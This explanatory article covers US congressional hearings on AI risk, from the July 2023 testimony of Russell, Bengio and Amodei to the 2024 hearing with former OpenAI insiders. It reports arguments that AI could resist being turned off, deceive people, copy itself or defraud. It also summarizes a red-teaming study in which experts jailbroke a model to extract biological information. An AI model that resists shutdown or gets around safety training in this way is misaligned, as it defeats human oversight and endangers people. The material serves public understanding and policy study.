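# Congressional testimony by AI safety researchers and former frontier-lab employees

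## What congressional testimony is and who has given it

Congressional testimony is evidence that a witness gives to a committee of the United States Congress, in writing and usually also in person, at a formal session called a hearing. Since 2023 the witnesses have included researchers who study how advanced AI could go wrong, the heads of companies that build it, and people who left those companies and wanted to describe what they had seen. Most of the companies are frontier labs, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The witnesses have warned of dangers ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks to human extinction, and many have asked Congress for specific laws. Committees publish the testimony, so it is easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether it changed what Congress spends its time on.

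### How a hearing works

A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, calls the hearing and chooses its subject. Staff for both parties then look for witnesses. *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (Carr, 2006) notes that the minority in the House has a right to call its own witnesses. The Senate has a similar rule. Many of the AI hearings took place in subcommittees, which are smaller groups of members with a narrower subject.

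Witnesses submit a written statement before they testify. Nearly all Senate committees require it at least a day before the witness speaks, and many set an earlier deadline, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committees seldom limit the statement's length, but at the hearing the witness gives only a short summary, typically about five minutes. Detailed requests and supporting evidence often appear only in the written statement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published his five-minute talk with a link to the full statement in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026).

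Members then take turns asking questions. Senate committees commonly alternate between the parties by seniority, though some use an "early bird" rule based on order of arrival. Several committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn, which leaves little time to follow up on a technical point. Committee staff often draft the questions. Members can send more questions after the hearing, known as questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing.

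A Senate committee must post a transcript or recording of a session within 21 business days unless the session was closed. Most committees later publish a fuller volume that can also include written testimony, answers submitted after the hearing, charts, and letters from people who did not appear in person. The record consists of all this material.

A hearing does not make law. Before a bill becomes law, a member has to introduce it, a committee usually amends it and votes on it in a session called a markup, both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. In Miller's *Transcript* (2023) of the third hearing in the first series on AI, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the series, describes the hearings as a means to legislation and hopes for a result by the end of that year.

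### What a committee can compel

Most witnesses testify because a committee invited them, and they have no legal obligation to accept. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents without OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said Altman had declined the subcommittee's invitation, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

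A subpoena, by contrast, is a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. A person who defies one can be prosecuted for contempt of Congress, a misdemeanor that carries up to twelve months in jail. Prosecution usually requires a vote of the full chamber and then a decision by the Justice Department, so it can take time. The majority party also mostly controls the power to subpoena. In August 2026 House Democrats, then in the minority, wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, pointed out that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make it happen. The Democrats could send OpenAI a list of questions on their own.

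Any senator may administer an oath to a witness. The Congressional Research Service notes that most Senate committees rarely ask for one at hearings about legislation and use it more at investigations and confirmations. Blumenthal's subcommittee was an exception. He swore in the witnesses at the September 2023 hearing and called the practice "our custom". A sworn witness who knowingly lies about something material commits perjury. A separate federal law on false statements applies even without an oath, but in Congress it mainly covers administrative matters and a committee's "investigation or review". Whether that phrase covers an ordinary legislative hearing is debatable.

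Either law applies much more readily to factual claims in AI testimony than to predictions. Investigators can check a former employee's description of a security lapse against documents and other employees' accounts. But a researcher's guess about when AI will overtake human experts is an opinion, and an honest opinion is not perjury even if it turns out to be badly wrong.

### Forums, briefings, letters and lobbying

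The best-known meetings between senators and AI executives in this period were the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized in the fall of 2023. These were closed-door meetings, not hearings. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither press nor public could watch and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. By their account, the resulting report dwelt on new funding and included little about guardrails.

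On 12 September 2023, Microsoft president Brad Smith testified under oath before Blumenthal's subcommittee and argued for requiring developers to get a government license for advanced AI models. Anyone can read that testimony, but the public had no comparable access to Schumer's first forum, where Smith was due the next day.

Hickok and Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had objected to the format from the start. They think the secrecy contributed to the failure of that period's AI bills because voters never learned why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Secrecy seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings on the same subject in the same months and their licensing proposal did not become law either.

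A private briefing is smaller and even less formal. Senators hear from experts and ask what they like, usually with no published transcript. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) describes a bipartisan example. Private briefings also include one-to-one meetings. Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the chip company, were due to hold some with Senator Mark Warner in July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (2026). A senator may learn more in such a meeting than at a hearing, but outsiders cannot check what the visitor claimed.

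Letters go both to and from members of Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to Schumer in June 2023, with the youth group Encode Justice, to ask for open meetings. In August 2026, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI with 23 questions, which resembled questions for the record but did not follow a hearing. A letter becomes part of a hearing's record only if a committee puts it there.

The law distinguishes testimony from lobbying. Under the U.S. Code (2003), testimony to a congressional committee, or a statement submitted for a hearing's public record, is not a "lobbying contact". A private conversation with a senator about a bill can be one, but not everyone who has such a conversation must register. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2008), a lobbyist is someone whose paid services include more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least 20% of their time for the client on lobbying.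 A chief executive who visits Washington a few times a year may well fall below the 20% threshold.

Many AI safety groups are nonprofits, and those with charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code face a second set of rules, which allow them only a limited amount of lobbying. For charities that choose to have their lobbying measured by spending, section 4911 makes an exception for technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. The request, such as an invitation letter, must come from the committee rather than a single member. An unsolicited statement urging members to pass a particular bill does not qualify for this exception, even though the same statement is not a lobbying contact if it is meant for the hearing record.

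### The witnesses

Four kinds of witness matter most here. They differ in what they know and in what they stand to gain.

**Outside scientists** work at universities or research institutes and speak from their knowledge of the field. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists two of them, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Such witnesses can explain why a technical problem is hard, but they may never have seen a company's unreleased models.

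**Current lab leaders** have also testified. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared at the same hearing as Russell. Such a leader can describe current systems and the company's plans in detail, but also runs a business that new rules would help or hurt.

**Insider witnesses** are people who worked at a large AI developer, or sat on its board, and testify about what they saw there. They can describe company conduct that outsiders did not see. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified in September 2024. Official witness lists do not always show a witness's insider background. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) identifies Saunders as formerly of OpenAI but gives only a Georgetown University post for Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

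**Independent evaluators** test AI models or investigate incidents without working for the developer. Chris Painter is the president of METR, a nonprofit that does this work. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing. If the developer gives them access, evaluators can offer some of the detail an insider could, while sharing less of the developer's interests.

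The four categories do not fit every witness neatly. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts, so his testimony mixed recollection with prediction. Chris Meserole, who testified in June 2026 (New Kerala, 2026), leads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and fits none of the categories.

These witnesses used several terms repeatedly. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Kokotajlo connected the last two in his testimony, warning that "the stakes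 of misalignment and loss of control will rise" as AI becomes more powerful, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

### The hearings since May 2023

Congress had heard testimony on AI before May 2023. That March, Merve Hickok told the House Oversight Committee that the country lacked the laws and expertise it needed. But the hearing on 16 May 2023, before Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee, drew far more attention, coming six months after the release of ChatGPT. Blumenthal opened it with a synthetic copy of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman's written testimony, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, mostly describes OpenAI's products and safety practices, and calls for rules that encourage safety while keeping the benefits of AI available. In person he proposed a new agency to license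 the most capable models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, agreed about the agency and wanted a safety review before wide release, much as regulators review drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Senators remarked on how unusual it was for a company head to ask for regulation of his own products. Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the subject in July, at what the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) counts as the second hearing of a series.

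Other committees approached AI as a security issue. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) concerned threats to national security, and a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) examined AI in cyber operations. In the House, the Homeland Security Committee (2025) heard from AI developers in December, and its *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) dealt with AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The table lists the main hearings and the witnesses most relevant to AI safety or to the labs.

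| Date | Committee | Title | Relevant witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary (privacy and technology subcommittee) | Oversight of AI: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary (same subcommittee) | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
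| 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary (same subcommittee) | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| 19 September 2023 | Senate Homeland Security (emerging threats subcommittee) | Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security | Jeff Alstott (RAND) |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary (privacy and technology subcommittee) | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (formerly OpenAI's board), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) |
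| 25 March 2025 | Senate Armed Services (cybersecurity subcommittee) | Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities | Jim Mitre (RAND) |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Algorithms and Authoritarians | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network) |
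| 17 December 2025 | House Homeland Security (two subcommittees) | The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape | Logan Graham (Anthropic), Royal Hansen (Google) |
| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security (cybersecurity subcommittee) | The AI Security Landscape | Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor Security) |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security (disaster management subcommittee) | Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly OpenAI), Paul Ohm (Georgetown) |
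| 1 December 2026 | House Science (research subcommittee) | Innovation at Work | Terence Tao (UCLA); none from a safety group or frontier lab |
| Early December 2026 | House and Senate, separate hearings | Hearings on Nvidia | Jensen Huang (former chief executive of Nvidia) |

The two December entries show what occupied Congress in the weeks after the midterm elections. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) was about the benefits of AI, and its witnesses were a mathematician, two company founders and the head of a veterans' group. The Nvidia hearings concerned the diversion of chips to China and Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that senators were already discussing subpoenas for Nvidia's board. Former lab employees testified again on 5 October, but to the New York City Council, as Gioino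 reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their committee chairs will then decide whom to invite to testify.

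## Expert warning: Russell, Bengio and Amodei before the Senate in July 2023

Expert warning is testimony in which specialists ask Congress to act on a danger that has not yet appeared. They can offer a theory, a trend and perhaps some early experiments, but no disaster has happened yet, so members have to decide how far to trust a forecast. The hearing of 25 July 2023 before Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee is the clearest example in this period. The gravest dangers its three witnesses described would come from AI systems that nobody had built yet.

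Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws, enforceable laws". The Senate Judiciary Committee's published record lists five of the subcommittee's eleven members as present, and four of them spoke. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks in case colleagues had written questions, but the published version lists none. Apart from the three written statements, the only submission is a newspaper article that Hawley entered.

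### Amodei on biological misuse

Dario Amodei grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present. Within two or three years, people might misuse AI systems that had become good at science and engineering. Later, systems that act on their own might become hard to control. He focused on the middle group, which he told senators presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity".

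Amodei's first premise in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) is that AI improves quickly and fairly predictably. He measured a system's power roughly as the number of chips that train it, multiplied by the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together these rates imply that power was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year.

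Amodei's second premise was that some steps in making a biological weapon take specialized knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that this scarcity helps prevent attacks. His third was that AI models at the time could already supply some of that knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from these premises that in two to three years there would be "a substantial risk" of AI systems filling in all the missing pieces, unless someone put safeguards in place. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

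The third premise came from a six-month study that Anthropic had run with outside biosecurity experts. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published a day after the hearing, describes the study. The experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of an Anthropic model. They worked without the monitoring tools that protect the public product, and they learned to "jailbreak" the model, or word requests to get around its safety training. The model seldom gave accurate, expert-level answers in most of the areas they studied, but it did so more often in some. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic judged that the extra help to an attacker, compared with the internet alone, was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It had not yet measured how much faster an attacker would work with a model than with a search engine, and it called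 this a very important experiment.

The study was therefore decent evidence that models contained some dangerous information, but much weaker evidence that they made an attack easier. Casagrande (2023) acknowledged this gap in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, which he sent to one of Schumer's forums that December. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had tested models for Anthropic with several dozen questions, asking each at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models answered almost all of them correctly at least some of the time. The firm also tried more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, on versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse, which gives Amodei's extrapolation some support.

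But Casagrande wrote that this kind of testing could not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a library could provide it just as well. A small experiment by the research organization RAND, with his firm's help, had compared teams planning a hypothetical attack. Teams with a language model did better on the operational parts of their plans than teams with only the internet, but the scientific parts did not differ significantly. He considered the result preliminary because the experiment had so few teams.

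Amodei did acknowledge limits. He called the findings "the first, nascent signs of risk", described them only in outline and offered any interested senator a private briefing on the details. He did not mention that the comparison with a search engine was still to come. (Anthropic's later tests, which it reported in *Strategic warning for AI risk*, found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help, though even the best plan contained critical mistakes.)

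### Bengio on loss of control

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his part in developing deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. He too was worried about biological weapons, but in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he gave more room to the possibility that people could lose control of AI altogether. His argument has five premises:

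1. AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks could arrive in anything from a few years to a couple of decades. Bengio had previously expected it to take between a few decades and a century.
2. AI at that level would probably go on to surpass people, because computers can learn from many sources at once, last almost indefinitely and copy their programs to other machines.
3. A system's abilities are separate from its goals, and nobody can guarantee that it will pursue a goal in the way its designers intended. Bengio compared this to a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so one party can keep to the letter of it and still defeat its purpose.
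4. A capable system may conclude that it cannot reach its goal if someone turns it off. It would then have a reason to resist, even if nobody gave it a goal of survival.
5. People tend to fix loopholes only after something has gone wrong. With a powerful enough system, the first failure could do irreparable harm.

Bengio concluded that governments have to act before such systems exist. That conclusion depends heavily on the first premise, which he acknowledged was uncertain. He thought AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning, though he suspected that researchers were close to finding them. He called the fourth premise "sound and real computer science" but gave no example of a system that had resisted being turned off.

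He also shifted some of the burden of proof. He wrote that if a superhuman AI had internet access and a bank account, he thought nobody could give strong guarantees that it would be unable to copy itself to other computers, make money by fraud or pay people to carry out tasks. The lack of such guarantees is a good reason to take the danger seriously if superhuman AI arrives, but senators could not judge from it how likely the danger is.

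The most useful part of Bengio's statement for lawmakers may be his list of four conditions for major harm, each of which he thought policy could influence. *Access* is who can use a powerful system and under what rules. *Misalignment* is the problem he compared to a contract. *Raw intellectual power* depends on algorithms, computing resources and data. *Scope of actions* is what the system can affect. An AI that controls weapons can do far more damage than one that controls a building's heating. A senator who doubted that anyone could solve alignment soon could still work on the other three conditions.

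At the hearing Bengio said that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He called this his own calculation but did not explain it then or in his written statement.

### Russell on control and forbidden conduct

Stuart Russell had spent about ten years on the question of how people can keep power "forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He began *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) with the usual approach to building AI, in which people supply an objective and a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve it. If the objective leaves out something that people care about, a more capable machine will pursue the wrong thing more effectively. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Such a machine may also gather resources, deceive people or prevent them from interfering if doing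 so helps it reach the objective. It does not need to be conscious to do this, just as a chess program beats a human player because it is better at chess.

His main real-world example was social media. He told the senators that algorithms trained to maximize clicks had "learned to do so by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". In one passage of his written statement, he wrote more cautiously that theory and simulations suggested this effect, but that researchers could not run large-scale experiments to test it because the companies would not cooperate.

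Russell thought the problem was worse with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody knows what their objectives are. These models learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell and sometimes to court each other, so a model might pick up similar goals. He cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 told the journalist Kevin Roose at great length that it loved him, and kept returning to the subject when he tried to discuss garden rakes. The episode fits Russell's hypothesis, but the chatbot could also have been merely continuing a love scene that had already started. As Russell stressed, nobody understood the internal workings of these models well enough to tell.

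Russell admitted that he could not write a safety rule that would stop only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. He proposed instead to forbid specific conduct and take off the market any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers, helps terrorists build biological weapons or defames a real person. He said the difficulty of preventing such behavior was "no excuse" for developers. A company that could not show that its system would never break the rules again might go out of business, and he expected this threat to direct money into understanding how AI systems work.

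Read strictly, the rule on defamation would have meant immediately recalling ChatGPT, the best-known AI product in the world. Russell described cases in which ChatGPT had invented accusations against real people, and he wrote that systems that do this "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". No senator asked him about this implication.

### What they asked for

The table combines the requests in the written statements with those the witnesses made in person.

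| Subject | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to oversee testing; in person, open to a new agency or wider powers for existing ones | National regulators to enforce global minimum standards; in person, a single US agency | A new federal agency with power to make rules |
| Licensing and registration | None | Licenses for companies and people with access to highly capable systems; registration of AI trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Licenses for providers; registration of hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs |
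| Testing and audit | Compulsory tests during training and before release, including tests by third parties and government security experts | Independent audits; safety documentation before training, before deployment and afterwards | Proof from the provider, before release, that a system meets safety criteria; third-party testing |
| Prohibitions | No release of models that fail the tests | Criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities | Recall of systems that break conduct rules; a compulsory shutdown mechanism; no algorithms that can decide to kill people |
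| Supply chain and security | Protection of chip-making equipment, chips and trained models; strict cybersecurity standards for labs | Limits on sharing sensitive biotechnology data | Computer hardware that checks software for safety before running it |
| Research money | Ways of measuring and testing AI, through NIST and a proposed National AI Research Resource | Safety research on the scale of spending to make AI more capable; secure laboratories to develop countermeasures | Far more federal support for safety research |
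| International work | None, apart from keeping the technology away from bad actors | A treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency | A coordinating body; possibly a joint research organization like CERN, the European physics laboratory |

Some of these requests reappeared later in the year in statements to Schumer's forums. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), written for one of the forums in December, drew on his July testimony. Bengio, in his statement, asked for an off-switch that a regulator could trigger.

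All three witnesses wanted binding rules rather than voluntary promises, and all had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They disagreed more about how the technology would develop. Amodei assumed in his forecast that more chips and better algorithms would keep producing more capable systems. Russell wrote that adding more data and computing power was "unlikely by itself to lead to AGI". He thought researchers still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including a way for AI to plan over long periods, and he would not predict when they would come.

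The two views are compatible on biology, since a model could become dangerous there long before it matched people at everything else. They are harder to reconcile on autonomous AI, which Amodei thought might come not long after the biological risks. Nobody on the subcommittee asked about the difference.

The witnesses proposed different remedies when Blumenthal asked about openly released models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio had advocated open source throughout his career, but he now wanted governments to prevent the release of more large pretrained models. He quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if the bombs were software. Amodei thought the risks from models already released were "relatively limited" and saw room for small and medium-sized open models, but he objected to releasing large models in the future.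 A company that keeps control of its model can monitor use, cut off a user or change what the model will do, and it loses these powers once people can download the model.

Russell favored liability, saying that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, the company would bear some of the blame. He did not expect liability to be enough because he considered it "essentially impossible" to police the spread of software, so he also wanted computers that run only programs they can verify as safe.

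Anthropic sold access to a model kept on its own servers, so Amodei's position also suited his business. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about its LLaMA models, but nobody from Meta was on the panel to answer Amodei.

### How the senators responded

Blumenthal had settled on much of his program before any witness spoke. He said in his opening statement that he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory ...", and he already favored licensing and independent testing. He wanted the agency to fund research into countermeasures as well as write rules, and he often compared the moment to Congress's failure to act on social media. The witnesses gave him support and useful detail more than they changed his mind.

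He added ideas of his own, such as a duty to report serious AI failures, modeled on aviation, and a right for individuals to sue in case the new agency became "captive" to the industry. He noted for the record that the witnesses were nodding at both ideas. Their nods are weak support, at least for the right to sue, because he had just acknowledged that none of them was a lawyer.

Hawley, the senior Republican, was more interested in who would own the technology. He pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10 percent, and asked whether Google might build Anthropic's model into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening and that he could not speak to the future. He explained that Anthropic trains its model not to produce misinformation, and Hawley asked, "do you tell it not to help massive companies make a profit?" Amodei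 replied that Anthropic was doing its best to make its systems ethical. Hawley answered that what counts as ethical would depend on who controlled the systems.

Hawley asked about banning Chinese components and about how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Amodei said he knew little about the first question, but he agreed that Taiwan was a concern and urged faster construction of chip factories in the United States. Amodei had made his request on the supply chain to keep AI out of the wrong hands, and Hawley redirected it toward economic separation from China.

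Hawley was also the main senator to raise jobs. He read from a *Wall Street Journal* article about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT at an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and said he wanted AI companies to employ Americans and pay them well. Amodei answered that Anthropic's training method needed less of this labor and that most of its contractors' workers were in the United States and Canada.

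Elections took up much of the first round. Russell warned that someone could use AI to tailor disinformation to a particular voter and then do the same for a million people "before lunch". Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, doubted that a small label at the end of a fake video would help, and Russell suggested a big red frame around any machine-generated image. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and about musicians whose work AI might copy. She also asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no.

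Only Blumenthal questioned the witnesses directly about biological weapons or AI that escapes control, and he tended to restate their forecasts in more alarming terms. He said they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that "it could also be a couple of decades".

The senators' summaries differ in the same way as their questions. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from Blumenthal's staff, gives autonomous and rogue AI its own section. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Hawley's office, covers Big Tech, supply chains and offshored jobs but omits the warnings of catastrophe. Those warnings got more notice outside Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons*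 (2023) led with them, and *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised both witnesses and members for discussing existential risk at all.

Senators were receptive to most of the main requests. Blumenthal spoke in favor of an agency, licensing, outside testing, safety research and a way to shut systems down, and he and Hawley included licensing in the framework they proposed that September. Senators rarely challenged the witnesses directly. Blumenthal came closest when he told Russell that, in his experience as a state attorney general, many consumers ignore recalls, and that any recall power would need "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce it.

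Other requests drew no discussion. Russell proposed safety-checking hardware, and Bengio proposed requiring people to identify themselves in person to open a social media account. Bengio also asked in writing for strict rules or bans on very advanced AI that might develop its own goals, such as systems using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers already used a form of reinforcement learning to train chatbots, so this request could have been among the most disruptive of the day, depending on which systems Congress restricted.

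The senators also did not discuss Amodei's written admission that rigorous safety standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that "this may be a necessary outcome". He left this out of his spoken statement. Blumenthal mentioned a pause only to say he did not think one would happen.

### Acting on a forecast that nobody can check

Senators had little means of testing these claims, because the details of Anthropic's biology study were too sensitive to publish and the strongest claims concerned future systems. The panel also had no skeptic, which makes the agreement among its three experts less persuasive. Russell mentioned in writing that some distinguished researchers dismissed language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without understanding them, but none of them was there to question Amodei's extrapolation.

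Russell used a story from physics to argue that it is better to "prepare now and then find we have plenty of time to spare". On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who looked to the atom for a source of power was "talking moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Bengio made a similar point by quoting the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off.

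Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but one well-chosen example does not establish that experts who predict a breakthrough are right, or how likely they are to be right. The argument is that if preparing is a small burden and failing to prepare could be fatal, even a modest chance of disaster justifies action. This works well for reporting rules or research on testing, which would be worth having even if the forecasts turned out wrong. It works less well for a ban on a common training method or a substantial slowdown, which would sacrifice a great deal if the danger never came. A senator could reasonably accept the warning and still support only the less burdensome requests.

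Russell's conduct rules reduce the need for prediction. A regulator can recall a system that breaks into other computers without predicting when AGI will arrive. But a recall comes after the harm, or at least after the first sign of it, and Bengio argued that the first failure of a powerful enough system might be irreparable.

Amodei proposed testing models regularly, which would turn at least part of the forecast into something people could observe. The results would show whether models were still poor at biology, and regulators would know before release if they had improved. Without such tests, he said, "we're blind". This seems to be the best of the three answers, because legislators would have to take the least on trust. It assumes that the tests work, however, and Amodei conceded that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. He also conceded that regulators would sometimes pass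 a system that later proved unsafe, so he supported recalls too.

Amodei also told the subcommittee to expect the biological risk in 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024, and to have restraints in place by then. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 he was still asking for binding rules and comparing AI with cars and aircraft.

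## Insider disclosure: former OpenAI and Google staff before the Senate in September 2024

Insider disclosure is testimony valued for facts that outsiders cannot get. Russell and Bengio could explain why a powerful AI system might be hard to control, but neither could tell senators how well OpenAI secured its models or what happened there when safety work conflicted with a launch date. On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee held its sixth AI hearing of that Congress and called four people who might know such things.

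William Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. Helen Toner had served from 2021 to November 2023 on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI. She left after the board fired Sam Altman and he returned within days. Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Hawley said the executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and he expected more candor from this panel.

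Only some of what an insider says is disclosure. An *observed fact* is something the witness saw or took part in, and investigators can often check it. A *report of belief* describes what people at a company think, and is good evidence of their opinions, though those opinions may be wrong. A *personal forecast* is the witness's own judgment about the future. Working at a frontier lab may improve that judgment, but senators cannot verify it when they hear it.

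### What holds insiders back

Until shortly before the hearing, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, Saunders told senators that the company gave every departing employee a restrictive non-disparagement agreement. It barred them from criticizing OpenAI or telling anyone they had signed, and they would lose all their equity in the company if they refused to sign. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or bound by the agreement.

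The agreements became public in May 2024. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it stopped using the terms. That August, a senator wrote to Altman about agreements that might illegally stop employees from reporting safety concerns to regulators, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The senator cited whistleblower complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and asked for records of how OpenAI had changed its agreements.

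In June, current and former employees of frontier labs had published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony*, reprinted it in full. The signatories argued that while governments had no effective oversight of these companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked the companies to make four commitments:

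- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money that employees had already earned
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to let staff raise concerns openly with those bodies or the public, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

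The signatories accepted that employees should first try an anonymous channel if an adequate one existed. But a company could decline all four commitments, and by September Saunders was asking Congress for legal protection.

Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Toner told senators that Congress had regulated technology so lightly that many worrying practices were legal, so it was unclear whether employees who reported them were protected. An employee worried about a dangerous model would have to guess whether the problem was financial enough for the SEC to cover. Saunders wanted protection for anyone who reports a suspected harm or risk to society. He also said employees did not know which part of the government could understand and act on a given problem.

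Mitchell had tried to work out on her own when reporting a problem would break a non-disclosure agreement. "It's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", she said, and the company has lawyers. *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024) describes a more basic problem, which is that most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a company can easily retaliate and claim that it did something else. As far as she could tell, this made the existing protections "virtually meaningless".

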